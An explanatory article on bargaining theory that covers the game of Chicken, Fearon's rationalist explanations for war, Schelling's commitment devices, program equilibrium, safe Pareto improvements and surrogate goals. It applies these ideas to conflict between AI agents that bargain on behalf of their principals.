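# Commitment devices and safe Pareto improvements in bargaining

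## Why do parties who could agree end up in costly conflict?

Bargaining is how parties with partly opposed interests settle who gets what. States bargain over borders, unions and employers over wages, and litigants over settlements. Some of these bargains fail, and the parties then fight, strike or go to trial, which harms all of them. A commitment device is anything that binds a party's later conduct in a way the other side can see, such as a contract, a public pledge that would be ruinous to break, an agent with fixed instructions, or a computer program whose code the other side can read. Economists have written about such devices since the 1950s, often as a means of getting a larger share. More recently, researchers, many of whom worry about how AI systems will bargain with one another, have studied whether the same devices can make failed bargaining less destructive. Their work centres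 on the safe Pareto improvement, a binding change to how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off whatever they would otherwise have done. This idea is meant to get around an obstacle that simpler agreements face, which a very small game can show.

### A game of Chicken

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a number for each player attached to every combination of actions. That number is the player's payoff. It measures how much the player values the outcome with everything included, from pride to repair bills. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each chooses to Dare (drive straight on) or to Swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version with these payoffs, player 1's first:

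| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In one equilibrium, player 1 Dares and player 2 Swerves, because player 1 would drop from 5 to 3 by swerving and player 2 from 1 to −9 by daring. In a second, the roles are reversed. In a third, each player Dares with probability 1/6. Against an opponent who does that, Daring and Swerving both yield 2.67 on average, so neither player has a reason to change, and the drivers crash one time in 36. The players rank the three equilibria in opposite orders, and the definition of equilibrium does not single out one of them. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

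One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves no player worse off and, in the strict sense, at least one better off. Every other cell of the table is a Pareto improvement on the crash. None of those cells is a Pareto improvement on another. For example, moving from (5, 1) to (3, 3) leaves player 1 two points worse off. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is a Pareto improvement on it.

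A party can have a representative bargain for it. A client sends a lawyer, a government sends a diplomat, and a firm may soon send an AI agent. The party whose interests are at stake is called the principal.

### The bargaining range

Real adversaries, unlike the players in Chicken, can usually talk to each other, which makes their fights harder to explain. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave this puzzle its standard form. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. Each would win a war with probability one half, and war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each state, so both should prefer any split that gives one state between 40 and 60 and the other the rest.

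In general, if the prize is scaled to 1, state A wins with probability *p*, and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the total cost of the war. An unequal balance of power moves the range without narrowing it. If A would win four times in five, the range in the example runs from 70 to 90. Even if both sides expect to gain more from war than they would lose, there is still a settlement they both prefer, so that expectation doesn't explain why they fight. The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided finely enough. Fearon thinks none of these assumptions is especially strong.

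Fearon accepts three explanations for why the parties fail to reach a deal in the range, though he finds one much less convincing than the other two.

**Private information.** Each side knows things about its own army or resolve that the other does not. If both states in the example are sure of victory, each wants at least 90, and no split can satisfy both. In fact, no split works once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.2. Sharing what they know is hard because a weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so neither can take the other's word.

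A party may knowingly risk war. Suppose one side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide 100 and does not know whether war would cost its opponent 5 or 30. A resolute opponent, whose cost is 5, refuses anything below 45, while a reluctant one refuses anything below 20. Offering 45 secures peace and leaves the proposer 55. Offering 20 leaves the proposer 80 if the opponent is reluctant, but leads to a war worth 40 to the proposer if the opponent is resolute. If both types are equally likely, the low offer is worth 60 on average, so a proposer who cares only about the average makes it and accepts an even chance of war. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal literature, describes this as a trade-off between risk and reward. It adds that a better procedure can remove the trade-off, because both sides will accept a mediator's proposal to divide the stakes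 in proportion to military strength. That remedy works only when both sides know how strong each is. When strength is private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because strong states will not settle without large shares, and weak states would claim the same shares if a large claim carried no risk of war.

**Some promises can't be enforced.** Sometimes both sides can see a good deal but know that one of them will break it. Baliga and Sjöström describe a weak government that faces rebels now and expects to be stronger later. If the rebels would win half the time today but only one time in five next year, then on the figures above their fallback drops from 40 to 10. A government that has promised them 40 a year will then have no reason to keep paying. Expecting this, the rebels may prefer to fight now, while their chances are better.

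**Indivisible prizes.** Some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon allows that this could cause a war between rational states but doubts that it often does, because the parties can pay each other, link the dispute to other issues, or take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts, although a state that loses the draw may refuse to honour it.

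States can also end up fighting without private information, commitment problems or indivisible stakes. Even if both know that the range of acceptable settlements runs from 40 to 60, they may not agree on where in it to settle. One may demand 58, expecting the other to accept 42, while the other demands 55, expecting the first to accept 45. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, argue that intelligence alone does not necessarily prevent this. There may be no single rational way to play a given game, and two very capable agents that start from different assumptions about each other can still make incompatible demands.

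### Winning by tying one's own hands

Incompatible demands would do little harm if the parties could always back down. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained why they may deliberately make themselves unable to. Within the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, each side would concede rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so arguments about who should concede are circular. A party can end this circularity by giving up its own freedom to concede.

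His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. If the buyer just says he won't go above $16,000, the seller need not believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. He now has good reason not to go above $16,000, and a seller who would rather sell at that price than not at all has to accept. A representative can serve the same purpose. If a board sends an agent with authority to pay at most $16,000, and cannot meet again for months, the agent's inability to offer more strengthens the board's bargaining position.

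A buyer's bet with a third party has limits as a commitment device. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, in which case the negotiation has only moved from the buyer to the third party. The seller must also see and understand the commitment, or the buyer gives up flexibility without gaining anything.

A more serious problem is that the seller can commit too. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. When the parties talk face to face, the first to make a final offer wins. When they bargain by post, an offer binds its writer at signing, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may therefore sign a final offer of $16,000 and the seller a final price of $19,000 before either receives the other's letter. There is then no sale, although both would gladly have traded at any price in between.

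Baliga and Sjöström analyse this situation as a game of Chicken in which to Dare is to attempt a commitment. If the burden of an attempt is small enough, the game has a single equilibrium, in which war happens with positive probability. Each side in the model takes a calculated risk, and neither is mistaken or irrational. They mention the Ohio valley in the 1750s, where Britain and France built forts and sent expeditions to stake their claims. Local forces clashed, and both governments found they could not back down from a war that, according to one historian, neither had wanted. The parties cannot simply agree beforehand to give up such tactics, since the tactics are part of the bargaining.

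The same thing could happen quickly between AI systems. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni's plan of work for the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems), describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each can verify what the other has locked in only after a delay, so both may lock in 60% before either sees what the other has done. In Fearon's example, war reduces each side's payoff by 20, and the deals both sides prefer to war range from 30 to 70. With those figures, an AI that faced a fixed demand for 60 and was still free to choose would take the remaining 40. Two AIs that had both locked in 60 would fight instead, for an expected 30 each.

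If the first commitment wins, everyone has a reason to commit early, before thinking much about what to commit to. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) named this pattern and warned that it could end in disaster if AI systems or their builders fall into it. Not everyone agrees that the problem is deep. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), first argued that an agent could avoid the problem by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. The post soon acknowledged a possibly fatal flaw in that argument and fell back on a narrower claim, that its scheme might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a catastrophe.

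### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Schelling's buyer binds himself to a price whatever the seller does. A conditional commitment binds a party to act in a way that depends on what the other party has bound itself to do, and it can achieve things that an unconditional commitment cannot.

The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the player who cooperated gets 0. In ordinary play, both defect. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a program game, in which the players instead submit computer programs that can read each other's text before acting. A player can, for example, submit a program that cooperates if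 the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

When both players submit this program, the texts match and both cooperate, earning 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The players meet only once, and they don't need to trust each other because each can read how the other's program would treat a different opponent. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

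The program needs to react to the other program's text rather than its action, because commitments that react to each other's actions can be contradictory. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with two shops that each advertise a price $50 below whatever the competitor charges. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. The contradiction disappears if each advertisement has to name a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might place. The paper also gives an example that needs no computers, in which each spouse in a divorce can hire either a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never the worse choice, and when both spouses do it they settle amicably.

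Tennenholtz's program is brittle because a single extra space in one copy makes both players defect. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld proposes a more robust program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does what the opponent's program would do against it. This doesn't require the two programs to be identical, and it behaves much like tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

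Such commitments can support a wide range of outcomes in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player has a floor, which is the payoff that the player can still secure when the others do their worst. In the Chicken table the floor is 1, because a player whose opponent is certain to Dare does best to Swerve. Tennenholtz proved that any payoffs which the players can reach by choosing their strategies independently, and which give everyone at least the floor, are the payoffs of some equilibrium between programs. Each program plays the strategy that produces those payoffs if all the texts match, and holds anyone who deviates down to the floor. Results of this kind are called folk theorems, after a similar, older result about repeated games.

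Kalai and colleagues went further for two-player games by letting the players' commitments coordinate on a lottery. In their example, two players who both fight get 2 each, and two who both give way get nothing. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If the players randomise separately, the most they can both expect is 3.125. If a fair lottery decides who gives way, they can expect 5 each. To run the lottery without a referee, each side submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the devices use only the fractional part of the sum, which neither side can bias alone. Both players can still choose to make no commitment. A later paper, *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), extends the result to players with private information, as long as the outcome gives nobody a reason to lie about what they know.

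### Which deal?

A weakness of these theorems is that they allow so many equilibria. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes, including lotteries, are the splits of 6 points from (5, 1) to (1, 5). Each gives both players at least the floor, so conditional commitments can sustain any of them as an equilibrium. The players already disagreed about which of several equilibria to play, and conditional commitments give them a continuum of equilibria to disagree about.

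The disagreement can be as dangerous as before. Suppose player 1 submits a program of Tennenholtz's type built to deliver (5, 1), and player 2 submits one built to deliver (3, 3). Because the texts differ, each program treats the other as a deviator and punishes it, which in Chicken means playing Dare. The players crash even though both submitted cooperative programs. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination, but suggest that people who can talk before they sign will usually sign the same contract. This is plausible for a house sale that both sides are eager to close, but less so in Chicken, where, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld note, each player has an incentive to say that it expects its favourite equilibrium, whether or not it does.

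The parties could try to settle the matter with a rule of fairness. The best known is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without agreement. In the war example, it gives each state 50. Parties can use it only if both accept it over rival rules that favour one side or the other, and DiGiovanni thinks even advanced AIs might fail to agree on a rule.

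The players of Chicken could also toss a coin to decide who Dares and who Swerves. This gives each an average payoff of 3 and rules out the crash. Whether it is an improvement depends on the default, meaning what the players would have got without the agreement. If they would have played the equilibrium in which each Dares one time in six, both gain, because their average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3. But a player who expects to Dare while the other Swerves expects a payoff of 5, so the coin toss would leave that player worse off.

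This can happen even when the players aren't certain. A player who thinks the other will Dare with probability *q* expects 5 − 14*q* from Daring, which is more than 3 whenever *q* is below 1/7. If both players are that confident, each expects more than 3 from playing the game, so their expectations add up to more than 6. No cell of the table, and no lottery over the cells, gives them more than 6 in total, and side payments don't change the total. So no fixed deal, however fair, would seem better to both players than playing the game. They therefore play, both Dare, and each gets −9.

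## What is a safe Pareto improvement?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves the result of bargaining open, unlike the deals that the confident drivers turned down, which all fixed it in advance. In the simplest case, the parties agree only that if their bargaining would have ended in a damaging conflict, a less damaging outcome will replace it. Otherwise, each party gets exactly what it would have got without the agreement.

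The idea of a safe Pareto improvement grew out of a narrower one, the surrogate goal. This is an extra goal that a principal gives its representative in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead of something the principal cares about. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a research overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, independently considered a similar idea. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) then developed a more general and formal theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, published first as a conference paper and in 2022 as a longer journal article.

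### The Demand Game

Their main example concerns two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. A country that demands without an army just sends its leader to make the claim. A country that refrains with an army gives up the desert but defends its existing territory. An armed country can invade an unarmed one. The payoffs are as follows, Aliceland's first:

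| | Bobbesia demands, armed | Bobbesia refrains, armed | Bobbesia demands, unarmed | Bobbesia refrains, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland refrains, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland demands, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country does better with either armed action than with either unarmed one, whatever the other country does. Both will therefore arm, leaving only the four cells in the top left corner. These have the structure of Chicken, with war in place of the crash.

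Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, whose judgement it trusts more than its own. The default instruction is to do whatever is best for the country. The parliaments don't know how the commissions will act on it, and even two very capable commissions may both demand the desert.

The parliaments can instead agree on new instructions. Each tells its commission to choose only between the two unarmed actions, and to value the results as if they were the results of the matching armed actions. They could do this by paying the commissions according to this table:

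| | Bobbesia demands, unarmed | Bobbesia refrains, unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands, unarmed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains, unarmed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions now face the same strategic problem as before, with the same penalty if both demand. If they bargain in the same way as before, the countries' own payoffs change as follows:

| What the commissions do | Countries' payoffs, default instructions | Countries' payoffs, new instructions |
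|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The artificial penalty keeps both commissions as cautious as they were, even though a clash no longer hurts anyone. Suppose the parliaments disarmed the commissions but let them work with the countries' real payoffs. Demanding would then yield 1 against a rival that demands and 2 against a rival that refrains, while refraining would yield only 0 and 1 respectively. Both commissions would therefore always demand, and each country would always get 1. A country that would have won the desert under the default instructions, and received 2, would be worse off.

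The instructions must also be conditional. If Aliceland disarmed its commission whatever Bobbesia did, Bobbesia could keep its army and collect 5, leaving Aliceland with −5.

### What the countries gain

The armed game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which each commission demands with probability 1/4. Against this opponent, demanding yields 2 × 3/4 − 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 on average, and refraining also yields 0.75. War breaks out one time in 16. The new instructions give each country 4 extra points on those occasions, or 0.25 on average. Each country's expected payoff therefore rises from 0.75 to 1.

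The argument does not depend on the figure of 1/4. If the chance of war is *w*, each country gains 4*w*, and neither needs to know what *w* is. The parliaments can even hold views that contradict each other. Suppose each parliament's commission will certainly demand, but each parliament thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other side will demand. Both expect 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.5 under the default instructions. Their expectations add up to 3, but the most they can share is 2, so, as in Chicken, no fixed deal could attract both. Under the new instructions each expects 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.9. Both therefore prefer the new instructions, even though both are badly wrong about the other side.

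Oesterheld and Conitzer go further and suppose that the parliaments can't or won't assign probabilities to what the commissions will do, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. A parliament then can't compare average outcomes, so Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes that leave nobody worse off whatever the commissions do.

The construction needs harmless actions to stand in for the harmful ones, and here the unarmed actions do so. Ordinary Chicken has no such stand-ins, because every way of swapping Dare and Swerve that removes the crash also makes a would-be winner worse off. Token games supply stand-ins for games that lack them, as a later section describes.

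### Why the word "safe"

The formal definition compares two games. Let Γ be the original game, and let Γ<sup>s</sup> be a game that uses some or all of the same actions but may give the representatives different payoffs. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome the representatives would reach in Γ, and let **u** be the principals' own payoffs. Then Γ<sup>s</sup> is an SPI on Γ if, with certainty, **u**(Π(Γ<sup>s</sup>)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) for every principal. It is a strict SPI if at least one principal also does better with positive probability. Both sides of the inequality use the principals' original payoffs, so raising the representatives' payoffs does not by itself count as an improvement.

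The representatives will play only one of the two games, so nobody can observe both outcomes. The certainty has to come from assumptions about how the representatives play, and Oesterheld and Conitzer make two such assumptions.

**Dominance.** An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never play such an action, and that deleting it from the game does not change how they play the rest. This lets the parliaments ignore everything outside the top left corner of the Demand Game. Deleting one action may leave others strictly dominated, and these can then be deleted too. The order of deletion does not affect which actions remain. It can when actions are only weakly dominated, meaning they are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, so the assumption does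 not extend to them.

The dominance assumption fails if the representatives can make their own commitments, delegate to others, or meet repeatedly. In a program game, for example, players may cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though defecting strictly dominates cooperating. If the two commissions could do any of these things, they might agree to disarm without being told to, and the parliaments could no longer take the armed game as their default.

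**Isomorphism.** Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions turns one into the other, apart from the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs. In symbols, there is a matching Φ of actions such that, for every player *i* and every outcome **a**,

*u*<sub>i</sub>(**a**) = λ<sub>i</sub> *u*′<sub>i</sub>(Φ(**a**)) + *c*<sub>i</sub>, with λ<sub>i</sub> > 0.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that if neither of two isomorphic games contains a strictly dominated action, the representatives play them in corresponding ways. In the Demand Game, the scale factors are 1 and the constants are 0 because the commissions' new payoffs are identical to the armed ones. Where several matchings exist, the assumption covers only one of them. For example, Rock–Paper–Scissors is isomorphic to itself under the matching that turns Rock into Paper, Paper into Scissors and Scissors into Rock, so if play had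 to follow every matching, a player who chose Rock would also have to choose Paper. The restriction does no harm, because if one isomorphism between two games improves the outcome for everyone, all the others do too.

This assumption fails when representatives respond to something the payoffs leave out. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on an option because its label or setting makes it stand out. Similarly, Bob, who leads the Bobbesian commission, might be reluctant to send an army but willing to send his country's leader, even though the penalties are the same. If both commissions would have refrained by default, Bob's willingness to send the leader would change the payoffs from (1, 1) to (0, 2), leaving Aliceland worse off.

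Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects the decision belongs in the description of the game. Two situations that differ in such context are then not isomorphic, so the assumption does not apply to them. This keeps the assumption tenable, but in practice the parliaments still have to work out whether anything besides the penalties would make their commissions treat the two situations differently.

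The assumptions are otherwise weak. The representatives need not play well or reach an equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this by imagining that each representative owns a book with one page for every type of game, where isomorphic games share a page. The representative deletes the strictly dominated actions, finds the page for the game that remains, and follows the instructions on it. Such representatives satisfy both assumptions, whatever the pages contain. If the instructions in Alice's and Bob's books are both to demand, the default instructions lead to war. Under the new instructions, the same pages lead both commissions to send a leader.

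Oesterheld and Conitzer connect the assumptions to the word "safe" through a relation they call outcome correspondence, which matches each outcome of one game with a set of outcomes of another. The correspondence Φ holds between Γ and Γ′ if Π(Γ′) is certain to lie in Φ(Π(Γ)). This means that if the representatives would reach a given outcome in Γ, they would reach one of its matches in Γ′. If an outcome of Γ has no matches, the representatives never reach it.

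Correspondences can be chained. The dominance assumption connects the full Demand Game to its armed corner, and the isomorphism assumption connects the armed corner to the unarmed game in the new instructions. The chain matches war with a harmless clash of claims, and every other armed outcome with its unarmed counterpart. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that one game is an SPI on another exactly when some outcome correspondence matches every outcome only with outcomes that are at least as good for every principal. So if both assumptions hold, a parliament can know that the new instructions won't leave it worse off, even if it doesn't know what its commission would have done under the original ones.

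### Making the instructions stick

Either country might be tempted to accept the new instructions in public and then send an army. The program games of the previous section can prevent this. Each parliament submits a program for its commission. If the two programs are identical, the commission plays the unarmed game as well as it can. Otherwise, it demands the desert with an army.

If Bobbesia submits anything else, it faces an invading army, and the best it can then do is arm and refrain, which gives it 0. The new instructions never give it less than 0, so it has no reason to switch. The same holds for Aliceland. More generally, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the play of any SPI is the result of some equilibrium of a program game, as long as the default gives each player at least its floor, as in Tennenholtz's theorem. Their programs differ from Tennenholtz's only in that they may contain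 the command to play a given game as well as possible, and the principal need not understand how the representative carries it out.

The same arrangement could use human representatives with contracts that refer to one another, a joint contract that takes effect once everyone signs, or software agents whose goals are written in public code on a blockchain. None of these removes the problem of multiple equilibria, and a game may also have several SPIs that favour different players. A later section covers whether a self-interested party would sign and how the parties would settle on one SPI.

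Amartya Sen (1974) and Werner Raub (1990) used altered preferences earlier, in work on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player can tell its representative to prefer cooperating if the other side cooperates and defecting if it defects. If both do so, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium that both prefer to mutual defection. If only one does, both defect. The altered preferences therefore act as a conditional commitment. In the Demand Game, the conditional commitment is separate, and the altered payoffs serve to keep the bargaining unchanged. Raub also assumes that what the players would do by default is known, whereas the parliaments don't know this.

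### When only one side can commit

Some SPIs need a commitment from only one party. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which two players each deploy a robot. Each robot picks one of two projects. Both players do better if the robots pick the same one, but the players prefer different projects. The robots also share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot can steal from it or not, and the second can tightly restrict access or leave it open.

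Stealing gives the first player a higher payoff whatever the second robot does, so the second robot controls access, and both players end up worse off than they would with open access and no stealing. If the first player commits her robot to not stealing, the second robot does better by leaving access open. In the 2021 version, this raises the players' payoffs from 4 and 2 to 5 and 3 if both robots work on her favourite project, and from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5 if both work on the other one. If the robots choose different projects, the payoffs rise from 1 each to either 3 and 2 or 2 and 2.

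A promise not to steal would not by itself make the change safe. The second player's payoffs all rise by 1, so his incentives in choosing a project stay the same. The first player's payoffs rise by 1 in three of the four combinations of projects and by 2 in the other, so the choice of project becomes a slightly different game, which the robots might play differently. To rule this out, she also has her robot value the four combinations as it would if it were still stealing and the other robot were still controlling access.

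Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that if she instead used her power to commit in Schelling's way, by binding her robot to her favourite project, the other side may retaliate because the commitment forces an unfair result on it. They cite the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division of some money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept almost any offer, yet in experiments people often split the money equally. An SPI gives the other side no such reason to retaliate, because that side does at least as well as it would have by default.

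### How hard are SPIs to find?

Finding an SPI like the one in the Demand Game takes two steps. The first is to delete the strictly dominated actions, which is quick. The second is to match the remaining actions with actions of the full game so that every outcome's match is at least as good for everyone. In the Demand Game, each country has 12 ways to match its two armed actions with distinct actions from its full list of four, which makes 144 combinations. Only two of these leave neither country worse off in any case. One changes nothing, and the other is the SPI already described.

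The number of combinations grows very quickly as more actions survive the first step. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a non-trivial SPI of this kind is NP-complete. This holds even with two players, and even if the search is limited to strict SPIs or to those that need only one party's commitment. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

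The result covers SPIs that follow from the two assumptions, in games whose payoffs are written out in full. A search is still manageable when few actions survive deletion, since it takes on the order of *m*<sup>l</sup> steps, where *m* is the total number of actions across all players and *l* is the number that survive. A party that is offered an SPI only needs to check it. The problem becomes easy if the parties can use token games.

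A related problem is to tell whether one given game is better than another. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study this problem in a more general setting, in which a principal picks a game for other people to play. Suppose a friend of Alice and Bob can replace their game of Chicken with a version that doubles every payoff and then adds 4. The two versions are isomorphic, so if Alice and Bob play them the same way and every original payoff is above −4, both do better in the new version. The friend doesn't need to predict which equilibrium they will play.

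The paper represents such problems as binary constraint structures. Each game is a variable, its possible outcomes are the variable's possible values, and each assumed outcome correspondence is a constraint on a pair of variables. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is preferred in every assignment that satisfies all the constraints. The preferences can be anyone's, such as one player's or the principal's. If the preferred outcome must be at least as good for every player, the improvement is a safe Pareto improvement.

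When the assumptions can be any correspondences, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A single assignment in which the supposed improvement has a worse outcome refutes the claim and is easy to check. Proving the claim requires ruling out every such assignment, and no known method does this quickly in general. Chaining correspondences, as in the Demand Game, and combining several that link the same two games will sometimes miss an improvement that follows from the assumptions.

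The paper then identifies a condition, called max-closedness, under which these simple rules find every safe improvement quickly. The condition requires a ranking of each game's outcomes such that, whenever a constraint allows *x*<sub>1</sub> with *y*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> with *y*<sub>2</sub>, it also allows the higher-ranked *x* with the higher-ranked *y*. The ranking need not reflect anyone's preferences. The dominance and isomorphism assumptions meet this condition. So does a looser assumption about games in which two players gain by coordinating on the better of two options. Under this assumption, if the payoffs change only in ways that favour the better option, players who would have chosen it still do, while those who would have chosen the other may now choose either.

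The earlier hardness result still holds, because the quick method works through an explicit list of games. In the Demand Game setting, the parliaments can assign any payoffs to any subset of the actions, so there are too many candidates to list. The 2025 paper also strengthens the NP-completeness result. The original proof concerned SPIs that can be derived by chaining correspondences, and Oesterheld and Conitzer extend it to every SPI of this kind that follows from the two assumptions, however it is derived.

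### A broader definition

In the definition used so far, the principals change the game that they hand to their representatives. Since 2024, researchers have also used a definition that starts from strategies. DiGiovanni, who developed this approach with colleagues, begins with a list **p** of programs, one for each party, that together determine what everyone does. An SPI is a transformation **f** that turns any such list into a new one, such that for every **p** in some set *P*, each party does at least as well when all follow **f**(**p**) as when all follow **p**.

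The Demand Game is a special case of this definition. In it, *P* contains every way of playing the original game that satisfies the dominance and isomorphism assumptions, and **f** changes the game but not the commissions' way of playing.

The transformation can also change how a conflict is resolved. Take again two AI systems that bargain over a prize worth 100. If their demands add up to more than 100, they fight, and each expects 30 from the fight. Let **f** add one clause to both programs: if the demands clash and the other program has the same clause, toss a fair coin for the prize. Each side then expects 50 instead of 30 when the demands clash, and nothing changes when they are compatible. This holds for every pair of demands, whether or not it is an equilibrium, and however the programs arrived at it.

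The example needs neither assumption. In the Demand Game, the parliaments have to assume that their commissions would treat an unarmed contest like an armed one. Here each new program makes the same demand as the old one because it contains the old program, and the other side can check this by reading the code. The wider definition also covers methods that do not change payoffs, such as DiGiovanni's renegotiation programs, which bargain as before and propose a less harmful outcome if conflict results. The definition still takes the original programs as given, so it leaves open whether a party that expected the coin toss would have submitted a more aggressive one.

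In the Demand Game, the new instructions are better for both countries than the default of telling the commissions to play the original game. But the 2021 definition does not guarantee that the SPI is better than the many other instructions the parliaments could have given. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for SPIs. DiGiovanni suggests closing it with a transformation that improves on every program the parties might have submitted, which removes the need to single out a particular default.

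## Can threats be redirected to a harmless target?

In the Demand Game, both countries changed their instructions. A party that faces threats can sometimes make a similar change alone, by giving its representative a surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who delegates some business decisions to an AI agent, and Alice, a rival who wants him out of the local market. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business if he doesn't leave. She has no other use for the advertisements.

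Suppose Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on hostile advertising, and Alice knows this. She can then threaten to burn the money instead of advertising. The threat to advertise is called the default threat, and the threat to burn money is called the surrogate threat. For illustration, suppose Bob would lose $300 and Alice would gain $300 if he left the market, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in lost sales.

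| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives in** | Bob −300, Alice +300 | Bob −300, Alice +300 |
| **Agent refuses, Alice carries out the threat** | Bob −1,000, Alice −100 | Bob 0, Alice −100 |

The columns differ only in what happens to Bob when his agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat. If the threat has been redirected, he loses nothing, and Alice is no worse off than if she had advertised. Her leverage is meant to stay the same because the agent gives in equally often to both threats. If it gives in 60% of the time and Alice always carries out her threat when it refuses, she expects 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = $140 from either threat. Redirecting the threat reduces Bob's expected loss from $580 to $180.

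Bob still loses that $180, because his agent sometimes gives up the market. He can't avoid this by letting the agent treat burned money as harmless, even though it is, because the agent would then refuse every surrogate threat and Alice would go back to threatening him with advertisements.

### Baumann's requirements

Choosing a suitable surrogate goal is harder than the example suggests. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) sets out several requirements and illustrates them with someone who fears death threats and therefore acquires a strong aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across.

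**Non-interference.** The new goal should not distract the agent from its real ones. An agent that hates to see money burned might waste Bob's resources campaigning against art installations that burn banknotes. Baumann's sphere avoids most of this waste because such spheres hardly ever occur. A more thorough solution is to make the goal dormant, so that the agent minds burned money only if someone burns it to carry out a threat. The agent must then tell threats from ordinary offers of trade, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult.

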